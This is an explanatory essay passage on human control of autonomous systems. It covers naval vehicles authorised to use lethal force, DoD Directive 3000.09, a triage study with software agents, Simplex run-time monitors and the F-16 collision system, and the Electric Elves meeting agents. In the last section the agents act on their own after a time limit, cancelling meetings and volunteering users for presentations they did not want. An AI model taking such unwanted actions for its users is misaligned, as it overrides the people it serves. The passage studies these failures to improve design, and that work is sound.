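All of this tests the orders, which rely on the tactical level to report outcomes correctly. If each report has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, all the reports over eight phases will be correct in only about 85% of missions. In the rest, the vehicle may approach the wrong boat even though its orders were thoroughly tested. Gillespie's final check has the same weakness because it also depends on the machine's assessment of its surroundings.

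### The pirate mission

The 2020 report by Brutzman and colleagues works through four missions of increasing difficulty. The third is the first in which the vehicle may use lethal force. Pirates in small boats are trying to seize a merchant ship, far from the naval commander who sends the vehicle. The mission is long, and the link may fail. It has five main phases:

1. **Launch.** The vehicle sets out under orders that the commander has approved.
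2. **Search.** It looks for the merchant ship and the pirates' boats.
3. **Approach and track.** It follows the boats and classifies them as friend, foe, neutral or unknown.
4. **Warning.** It warns the pirates, while the commander controls the pace at which the confrontation escalates.
5. **Attack.** If the pirates provoke it, it attacks them to defend the merchant ship and stays with the ship.

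The vehicle needs the commander to confirm the classification of the boats and to order any use of lethal force. It can search and track without permission, so it can continue doing both if the link is lost.

Without a communication link, whether the vehicle can attack depends on when the commander gives permission. The report allows the commander to give it in real time or in advance, with the authorisation stored in the vehicle's memory. If the orders require real-time permission, the vehicle can't obtain it, and under the general rule for exceptions it would hold and await instructions. If the commander gave permission before the link failed, the vehicle could open fire without further contact.

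A commander who gives permission in advance has to imagine the type of situation it will apply to. Suppose a commander authorises force against any boat that fires near the merchant ship, and a coastguard boat later arrives and fires warning shots at the pirates. A commander with a working link to the vehicle would probably distinguish the coastguard from an attacker, but a vehicle without a link has to rely on its own classification.

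The report also lists "time-outs for delegation" among the ways of writing rules of engagement into a mission. This could mean that authority passes to the vehicle if the commander doesn't answer in time, so the attack goes ahead, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It could also mean the opposite, that the vehicle's authority expires without an answer and the attack doesn't happen. Anyone approving such a mission would need to know which arrangement it uses.

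The report warns that failing to receive a single message, perhaps one that deals with permission, can amount to losing control of lethal force. It proposes that ships keep a tamper-resistant ledger of all the orders they send and receive. The ledger would help an enquiry establish what the commander had authorised, but it could not ensure that a cancellation reached the vehicle.

The fourth mission shows why permission might be worth the delay. An adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals at once and attacks, which is a war crime. In the other, the vehicle compares the signals with other evidence and needs human permission to attack. It doesn't get permission, so it reports the threat and starts looking for the real enemy.

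The report argues from this comparison that ethical control also makes forces more effective. However, its authors wrote both versions, and the second adds both better identification and a human check, so it's unclear which of these changes saves the hospital ship. A commander who saw only the false signals might have approved the attack. Restraint can also endanger a crew. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, and according to the same report, the crew's rules of engagement hindered their response as the boat approached.

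### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, what kinds of target it may attack and for how long. Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, although some defensive systems are exempt. The Department can amend or cancel the directive on its own authority, so this wording may be out of date in late 2026.

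The 2012 edition also prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle, if it lost contact, from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2013 paper by Brutzman and colleagues describes the group's vehicles as semi-autonomous under that year's guidance. In its example, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine area that the pursuing vehicle may not enter. The vehicle either gives up and returns to base or refers the decision to its command.

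Both versions of the pirate mission could arguably meet such a rule. The version with real-time permission clearly does, since the vehicle can't attack without a link. The version with advance permission does only if "boats that fire near the merchant ship" counts as a group of targets that the operator has chosen. If the phrase is only a description that the vehicle uses to choose boats, then the machine is selecting the targets.

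### Which decisions belong to people

Critics of autonomous weapons usually ask for more than appropriate judgement. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) propose a demanding one, in which people make all the moral decisions. They count any decision that affects human values as moral, including whether to fire a missile or fly a camera low over a family's garden. The person must have enough time and information to decide, and a machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

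A person who only presses the approve button would not meet this standard. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, make the same point with two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and someone in the chain of people behind it must understand and accept responsibility for what it does. An operator may fail the second condition just because the system gave them too little information.

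Accountability, Gillespie's main requirement, is one reason to reserve moral decisions for people, but it doesn't show that people will decide better. Another reason is that moral judgement depends on context. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a situation from the war in Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters shoot at US soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can call in an air strike, enter the building or withdraw, and the legal principles of distinguishing civilians from fighters and keeping harm proportionate offer little guidance. Present machines may be bad at such judgements, but this argument would weaken if they improved.

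Another argument against letting machines decide to kill is that they don't feel grief, fear or regret, so their moral reasoning may be only a shallow imitation. People who find this convincing will object even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Armed forces still have practical reasons to want autonomy. An enemy can jam the communication link, an attack may come too fast for a person to respond, and there may be more robots than people to control them. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept some autonomous fire. They give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without human intervention. They accept this use in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They suggest restricting autonomy to suitable contexts instead of banning a technology everywhere, partly because a complete ban could expose soldiers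 to fire that a robot might have faced in their place.

Like the Law Commissions, they warn against blaming a person who was in no position to make the decision. A naval commander with ten seconds to approve an attack might be such a person.

### Deciding earlier

They distinguish prior control, which a person exercises before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which a person exercises while the problem is unfolding. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

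To plan this, they use team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide a task. For example, three patterns could apply to a drone watching an area where civilians may appear. In the first, a person monitors the drone and takes over when civilians come into view, weighing their privacy against the need for a thorough search. In the second, a person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone keeps to that rule. In the third, the drone detects that the situation has become morally sensitive and refers it to a person. With this last pattern, the person doesn't have to monitor the drone constantly, but the drone has to be able to identify which decisions are moral.

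The group tried some of these ideas on eight soldiers, who walked through a virtual town on a treadmill with a team of unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that control mattered to them but should not increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight. The simulation was an early design exercise that did not compare the patterns, but the soldiers' concern about workload is a good reason to take prior control seriously.

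Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between a machine carrying out a human decision and making its own. Most people would say that a guided torpedo only carries out the decision to fire it. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship must interpret more, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat must interpret more still. The pirate mission with advance permission is roughly comparable to the unmanned boat, although the commander confirms the classification if the link is working.

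### When the machine frames the choice

Even that confirmation may leave much of the decision to the machine, because the vehicle chooses which boats to report and labels them before the commander sees them. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that a system which only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force.

This is a problem for their definition, which rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, it would forbid the classifier. It would also forbid software that predicts civilian casualties for a commander, which they treat as an acceptable form of joint work. A workable definition has to permit some influence and include a way to determine how much is too much.

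The apartment building example shows how strong this influence can be. If planning software gave detailed estimates for an air strike and a ground assault but left out withdrawal, the officer would still make the final decision. But withdrawal is the most cautious option, and an officer under fire might not think of it. Gillespie's interface shows the options the machines evaluated, so it helps only if the right ones are among them.

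The software could give its reasons, list the options it rejected, or wait for the officer to state a view before giving advice. All of these take time, and the officer may have little of it.

### An experiment with medical triage

The closest experiment on these questions comes from medicine. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven Dutch health professionals to sort patients during a simulated pandemic. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. The participants could send each patient home, to a general ward or to intensive care, but there were too few beds. Patients got worse while they waited for a decision.

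Each participant first sorted 16 patients alone and then a new set with each of three software agents:

| Design | What the agent did | What the human could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Gave advice and survival chances | Made every decision |
| Dynamic task allocation | Took routine cases and passed on morally sensitive ones | Decided the rest and could change the allocation |
| Supervised autonomy | Made every decision, using values the human had stated beforehand | Watched, without being able to intervene |

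The researchers asked participants to think aloud as they worked, and then interviewed them. They used short questionnaires about control, responsibility and the agents' explanations to find topics to follow up in the interviews. They wrote their own questionnaire on control because no validated one existed for such teams. Participants rated the realism of the task at about 76 out of 100.

The participants felt most in control with decision support, because they made every decision themselves. But many took advice that differed from their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. They assumed the agent represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, who had sorted the same patients with no limit on beds. The participants'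 sense of control was therefore a poor guide to how much the agent influenced them, which supports the objection about framing.

With dynamic task allocation, the work went faster, and everyone valued being able to overrule the agent. One participant deliberately left patients with it so that they would get care sooner. Handing over the routine cases left participants with fewer decisions to make, but most found it hard to keep an overview. The agent's decisions used up beds that their own patients might need, so they felt they had to watch its patients too. Participants' average agreement that they felt responsible for the patients fell slightly, from 4.58 out of 5 with decision support to 4.16 with dynamic task allocation.

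The agent used a very simple rule to recognise a moral decision. It referred patients to the human if they had the same score and there was only one bed. It gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones, then added or subtracted up to a quarter of a point for each of four characteristics, depending on which patients the participant had said they would favour. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

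Suppose a participant chose to favour people under 60, medical workers, women and parents. A childless man of 70 with severe symptoms and no medical job would score 3 − 4 × 0.25 = 2 and go to the ward. A nurse of 40 with children and average symptoms would score 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 and go to intensive care. Most people would consider this a moral decision, but the agent would keep both cases because the scores differ and the rule for ties would not apply. The human could take them back, but only after noticing them. This hypothetical example follows from the published rules and shows how an agent that refers only moral decisions depends on someone's definition of "moral".

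Supervised autonomy was the least popular design. All the participants were uncomfortable that they couldn't overrule the agent, and they didn't feel responsible for its decisions. None felt that stating their values in advance had given them control, even though some thought the agent had followed those values. This is discouraging for prior control, though a naval commander who has tested every path of a mission might feel more responsible than someone who answered four questions about patients.

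Time pressure also kept most participants from reading the agents' explanations during the task, though they valued them in hindsight. One said that, with the autonomous agent, reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias, since some participants trusted the agents too much to check the explanations, which were meant to prevent excessive trust.

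The study was exploratory, and its results are weak evidence for ranking the designs. The participants all used the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences, and technical problems kept one of the seven from trying task allocation. The paper also reports preferences inconsistently, saying in one place that three participants preferred decision support, in another that five ranked it first, and in a third that all seven preferred it. The researchers mainly recorded participants' experiences, so the study doesn't establish which design led to the best decisions.

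It shows even less about weapons. The patients were not trying to deceive anyone, unlike the enemy in the hospital ship mission, and the link between human and agent never failed. The participants were not officers trained in rules of engagement. Perhaps most importantly, delay has different consequences. A patient who waits for a decision gets worse, so a slow human is a reason to let the agent act. If a commander is slow to approve an attack, the people in the boats stay alive for the moment, though the crew of the merchant ship may be harmed by the delay.

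## Aircraft safety systems that act without asking

A machine dealing with a patient or with pirates can usually wait a few seconds for a person's decision, but a diving aircraft may hit the ground in that time. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A pull-up alarm sounded, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times. At about the third call, the F-16 automatically rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

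*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to exceed safe limits. The complex controller can be a neural network or, as in this case, a human pilot. The system does not refer the decision to an operator, because its designers have decided beforehand what it will do.

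### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind began as a way to upgrade software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a method for installing a new controller while a system is running, demonstrated on equipment for making semiconductors. Lui Sha, one of the four authors, applied the method to aerospace in 2001. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) quotes his summary of the idea, "simplicity to control complexity".

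A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one normally runs the system, although nobody has fully verified it. The backup is simple enough to verify but usually performs worse. A monitor, which engineers also have to verify, watches the system and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. Gillespie's authorised power is a list of permitted actions, whereas a Simplex monitor may allow a command and then block the same command a second later because the vehicle has moved.

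The monitor therefore has to check more than whether the vehicle is currently within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the backup can also keep the system within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time.

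### How long a vehicle can wait for an answer

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at speed v, continues at that speed for t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a. The distance it needs is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 40 m to stop. A switching delay of 0.1 s adds 2 m. If the vehicle also holds its speed for 5 s while it waits for a human, it travels another 100 m and needs 142 m in total.

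| Distance to the obstacle | What the vehicle can do |
|---|---|
| More than 142 m | Ask a human and keep its speed for 5 s while it waits |
| Between 142 m and 42 m | Drive on for now, but not wait 5 s for an answer at this speed |
| 42 m | Brake, because the monitor must act |

In the middle zone, the time left for an answer shrinks quickly. At 100 m, the human has 2.9 s. A vehicle can gain time by slowing down as it asks. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² during the 5 s wait, it needs about 112 m to wait and then stop, instead of 142 m. At a higher speed of 40 m/s, it would need 364 m.

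A design that relies on a person's response can be formally correct without accounting for whether the person will respond in time. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software copilot for an air taxi that tells the pilot when a position sensor is unreliable and leaves the decision to the pilot. They proved safety properties of the team assuming that the pilot responds, and left late or missing responses to future work.

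### What the monitor checks

In each control cycle, a Simplex monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would take the vehicle by the next cycle. If the backup could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through, and otherwise the backup takes over. The monitor in the example checks ten times a second, and the vehicle moves 2 m between checks. At 43 m, one more cycle would bring it to 41 m, which is too close, so the monitor brakes immediately and the vehicle stops with a metre to spare.

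The proof that this works assumes the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. If a command would lead to another recoverable state, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the command and the backup keeps the vehicle in a recoverable state. The vehicle therefore never reaches a state from which the backup can't save it. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

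It is difficult to determine which states are recoverable. For a car on a straight road, the stopping formula is enough. For an aircraft, engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the result may be much smaller than the true region, which would make the monitor intervene too early. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle. This works better when the surroundings change, but the forecast is less accurate for longer manoeuvres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the estimate of the safe region as the main constraint on safe switching.

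*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup software does not have to be verified, because the system checks plans as it runs. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the vehicle can follow the last plan that passed the check.

All these guarantees depend on the monitor and the backup continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must execute in every control cycle, so an operating system crash could remove the protection. The guarantees also depend on an accurate model of the vehicle. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that starts to brake 42 m from an obstacle will hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

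Designers also have to decide when to return control. If the monitor hands it back as soon as the vehicle is safe, the complex controller may drive back to the boundary, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out moving parts. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be stable as well as safe. Another is to alter the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires, which gives smoother motion but takes more computation.

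### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the student pilot. The US Air Force introduced it on its F-16s in 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It always uses this manoeuvre, partly because engineers could verify it in advance and partly because pilots knew it from their training.

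Its requirements have an order of priority that may seem backwards:

1. **Do no harm.** The manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system doesn't act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.
2. **Do not interfere.** It doesn't act during landings, and the pilot can choose the level of protection.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It pulls up when the predicted path is too close to the terrain, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

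If a navigation sensor fails, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the first rule, the fail-safe is therefore to do nothing and leave the pilot in control, so a fault can remove the pilot's protection.

The second rule explains why the system waits until the last moment. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever they approached the ground would disrupt their missions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the pilots' reactions to decide when an intervention would be a nuisance. They count it as acceptable if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre could still clear the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

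Waiting also gives the system information about the pilot. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the lack of a reaction suggests something is wrong. The system doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, the kind of inference Vogl considers unreliable.

The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it manually or switch the system off. A "min" setting reduces the safety margin for very low flying. A disoriented pilot could interrupt a rescue by mistake, a risk the designers accepted. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch helped to win the pilots' trust.

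False alarms could have destroyed that trust. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose an earlier trigger raised the share of crashes the system could prevent from 98% to 99%, but the extra false alarms led one pilot in ten to switch it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, the system would prevent only about 89% of crashes. The priorities are reversed for a lift door, because it must hardly ever miss a person in the doorway and an unnecessary stop does little harm.

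The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The figure comes from an undated AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and is higher than AFRL's earlier official count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the system was being expanded and upgraded but gave no new total.

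The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities result from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. By these figures, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 fatalities. The count of rescues comes from operational flying, so it is strong evidence that the system works in practice. However, it excludes unnecessary interventions and crashes in which the system was off or failed to act.

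### Several monitors and one arbiter

An aircraft can be about to break several limits at once. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which grew out of the F-16 work, has a separate monitor for each danger, including one for the ground, one for forbidden airspace and one for emergency landings. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* favours several simple monitors over one complex one because they are more robust and easier to verify. A NASA project record describes the architecture as a hierarchy in which predictable systems have authority over those that learn.

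Each monitor can request a manoeuvre and report how serious the consequences of a violation would be. An arbiter called the "Moral Compass" selects the request from the monitor that reports the most serious consequences. Its rules determine when safety comes before the mission, and when human life comes before the aircraft. A drone that lost power might therefore have to come down in an empty field, even if it might have reached a runway by gliding over a crowd.

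Dealing with the worst danger first can still break a less important rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. EVAA might climb first and turn away only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary. This may be acceptable if the boundary protects residents from noise, but it could be dangerous if there is other traffic on the far side. NASA lists a conflict of this kind among the flight-test accomplishments, involving a route, a no-fly zone and an obstacle 600 feet tall.

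A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems. The Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System combines protection against hitting the ground and other aircraft, so it won't steer into the ground to avoid another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that integration performs better but greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to add, but each new one must be tested for conflicts with the others. Six monitors form 15 pairs to test, and a seventh adds six more.

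The arbiter also needs reliable data. EVAA has an integrity manager that checks its own health and the consistency of the sensor readings. It also has a second switch for emergencies in which that integrity degrades. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the Covid-19 lockdowns forced the team to move from flight tests to linked simulators. Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA delivered a version to several other agencies for possible use.

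### The ASTM F3269 standard

Hook and Skoog recall that the Federal Aviation Administration called this work "the golden ring for certifying autonomy". A working group at the standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers unmanned aircraft with software or hardware that was not developed to the usual aviation standards.

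One type of aircraft safety system uses two limits, an inner threshold and an outer boundary. When the aircraft crosses the inner threshold, a monitor activates a recovery function, which must keep the aircraft inside the outer boundary. The aircraft may then return to normal operation or continue safely under the recovery function. If it crosses the outer boundary, the system has failed. The gap between the two limits must allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

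Designers must also calculate where the protection works. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and D_R the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, then the coverage is:

D = D_M ∩ D_R

Suppose a drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 m, but its only recovery function is a parachute that needs at least 30 m to open. The system then covers only heights from 30 m to 120 m, so the designer must either add a recovery function for lower heights or forbid the drone to fly there. Forbidding low flight would rule out ordinary take-offs, so the parachute alone would not be enough. Even between 30 m and 120 m, the monitor has to detect a problem early enough for the parachute to work.

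Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective parts need the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have required. If an autopilot failure could cause a fatal crash, the monitor must meet the strictest standard. The benefit is that the monitor is usually much simpler than the autopilot.

The standard leaves several other problems to the designer's judgement. It recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate but sets no number, and it advises designers to prevent frequent switching. If monitors can disagree, it requires an arbitrator but does not specify how to rank dangers by severity.

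A human can also serve as the recovery function. The system would then refer decisions again, and the human's response time would add to the delays. In the stopping example, this would move the inner threshold from 42 m to 142 m, so the monitor would raise many more alarms about obstacles that the complex controller was going to avoid anyway.

### Monitoring a controller that learns

Run-time assurance is attractive for machine learning because testing alone can't show that a learned component is safe enough. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure occurs about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to log that many. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds that engineers can't trace anything in a learned component's code to a particular requirement, as they would with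 ordinary aviation software. It proposes putting the component inside a run-time assurance system.

In one case study, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to control groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof applies to the aircraft model in the study, and a real aircraft can behave differently.

The rescue record of Auto GCAS doesn't transfer directly to such controllers either, because it comes from trained pilots, who rarely need rescuing. Suppose a rescue works 98% of the time. If a pilot needs one every 100,000 flight hours, a rescue will fail about once in 5 million hours, compared with once in 5,000 hours for a learned controller that needs one every 100 hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the controller could need a rescue no more than once in 20 million hours. The ASTM standard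 therefore warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, note that it is hard to assess how well run-time monitoring and similar measures work. If a monitor never intervenes, the controller may be excellent or the monitor may be failing to detect dangers.

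### When "safe" has no boundary

The ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor because it doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and everyone agrees that aircraft should avoid crashing into it. Other aircraft are harder because their pilots may turn, and people are harder still because the system first has to recognise them, as in Gillespie's final check.

Some values are difficult to express as a distance. The monitors planned for EVAA's second phase include one for privacy and personal space. Designers could give it a minimum distance from houses, but a drone with a good camera can invade someone's privacy from farther away. Similarly, a monitor can keep a naval vehicle out of a forbidden area, but it can't determine whether a boat in the permitted area deserves to be attacked.

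Simplex also needs a backup that is known to be safe. A car can stop, and an aircraft may be able to circle in clear airspace. Gillespie's carebot has no such backup when a patient keeps refusing medicine, because neither stopping nor continuing to offer it is reliably safe. The robot therefore has to ask a human operator while there is still time for an answer.

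## The Electric Elves office agents and unanswered questions

A machine may refer a decision to a person in good time and still get no answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a project in which software assistants managed the researchers' own meetings. Each user had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation and order lunch.

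*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) uses the project to study adjustable autonomy, in which a machine changes how much it decides for itself, usually by passing some decisions to a person. Friday's hardest decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. It could estimate this from the user's location, tracked by devices such as a GPS receiver on a handheld computer, but the user usually knew better. Friday could ask through the user's workstation, handheld or phone, but a late answer could waste the time of colleagues already waiting in the meeting room.

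### Learning when to ask

Whenever the first version of Friday had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. One tree chose an action and the other chose whether to ask first.

Early tests went well, but an agent that had asked a question would wait indefinitely for the answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. They then ran the system around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes:

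- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- David Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was following a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
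- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after the time limit had expired.

More training might have corrected the rules eventually, but Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount of data.

### Why five minutes was the wrong limit

The simplest cost rule for asking assumes that the user will answer. Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, an hour on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, 63% of workstation replies would arrive within a five-minute limit, compared with only 8% of handheld replies and about 0.2% of decisions about presentations. Friday therefore had almost no chance of getting Tambe's answer about a presentation in time.

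Waiting indefinitely for an answer avoids hasty decisions but holds up colleagues. A single choice between asking and acting therefore risks either a long delay or a hasty decision, and no fixed time limit suits every question. The researchers replaced that single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that either hand the decision to someone or allow more time by changing the team's arrangements. Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting if no reply comes, and finally decide for itself.

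Friday has to plan the sequence in advance because the value of each step depends on the later ones. An agent that plans only five minutes ahead may keep choosing a five-minute postponement, even though one long postponement would annoy people less than 50 short ones.

### The value of waiting

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each. Suppose an agent asks a human and takes the decision back after T minutes if there is no reply. Let p(t) be the probability density of a reply after t minutes, and S(T) the probability that no reply has come by time T. If the human's decision is worth Q_H, the agent's is worth Q_A, and having waited t minutes costs the team W(t), the expected utility is:

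EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases where the human replies in time, and the last term covers those where the agent has to decide.

For example, suppose replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a minute, the human's decision is worth 10 more than the agent's, and the penalty for waiting t minutes is W(t) = 0.05t². Waiting then gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 a minute, while the penalty grows by 0.1t a minute, the derivative of W(t). The gain is larger for the first 10 minutes, so the agent should wait that long and then take over.

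With these numbers, the expected gain over acting at once simplifies to T × e^(−0.1T):

| Agent takes over after | Chance that the human has replied | Expected gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 3.0 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 3.7 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 2.7 |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 0.1 |

An agent that never takes over gains nothing on average, because occasional very long waits cancel out the benefit of the human's better decisions.

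The result depends heavily on how the cost of waiting grows over time. If waiting cost a steady 0.5 a minute, the gain would always exceed the cost, and the agent should wait as long as it takes. At a steady 1.5 a minute, the agent shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the cost doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the human indefinitely.

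However, the chance of a reply probably doesn't stay constant, because silence suggests that the user is away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user is away and will never answer, and that otherwise the user answers at a rate of 0.2 a minute. The average rate starts at 0.1, as before, but falls with every silent minute. With the same costs, the agent should now take over after about 5 minutes instead of 10.

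Postponing the meeting offsets the penalty for waiting. In the original example, a ten-minute postponement at the ten-minute mark returns the agent to its starting position, which was worth 3.7 more than acting at once. The agent should therefore postpone instead of deciding if the disruption is less than 3.7. Each further postponement annoys people more, so at some point postponing again stops being worthwhile.

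### Choosing a strategy with a Markov decision process

A user who walks from an office to the car park becomes harder to reach, so the agent's best strategy can change while it is acting. The researchers handled this with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Each state records facts such as the time left before the meeting, the user's location, any reply and the number of earlier postponements. The agent can ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user will attend.

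For each action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward or penalty. An algorithm called value iteration gives every state a starting value and then improves these values in rounds. In each round, it finds the action for each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of the states that may follow. When the values stop changing, the result is a policy, which lists the best action for every state. Friday's model had about 2,800 states for each meeting. One policy was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there was no reply. A fourth postponement had an infinite penalty, so no agent would choose one.

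The researchers also calculated the value of some simple strategies, assuming that the user stays in one place:

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

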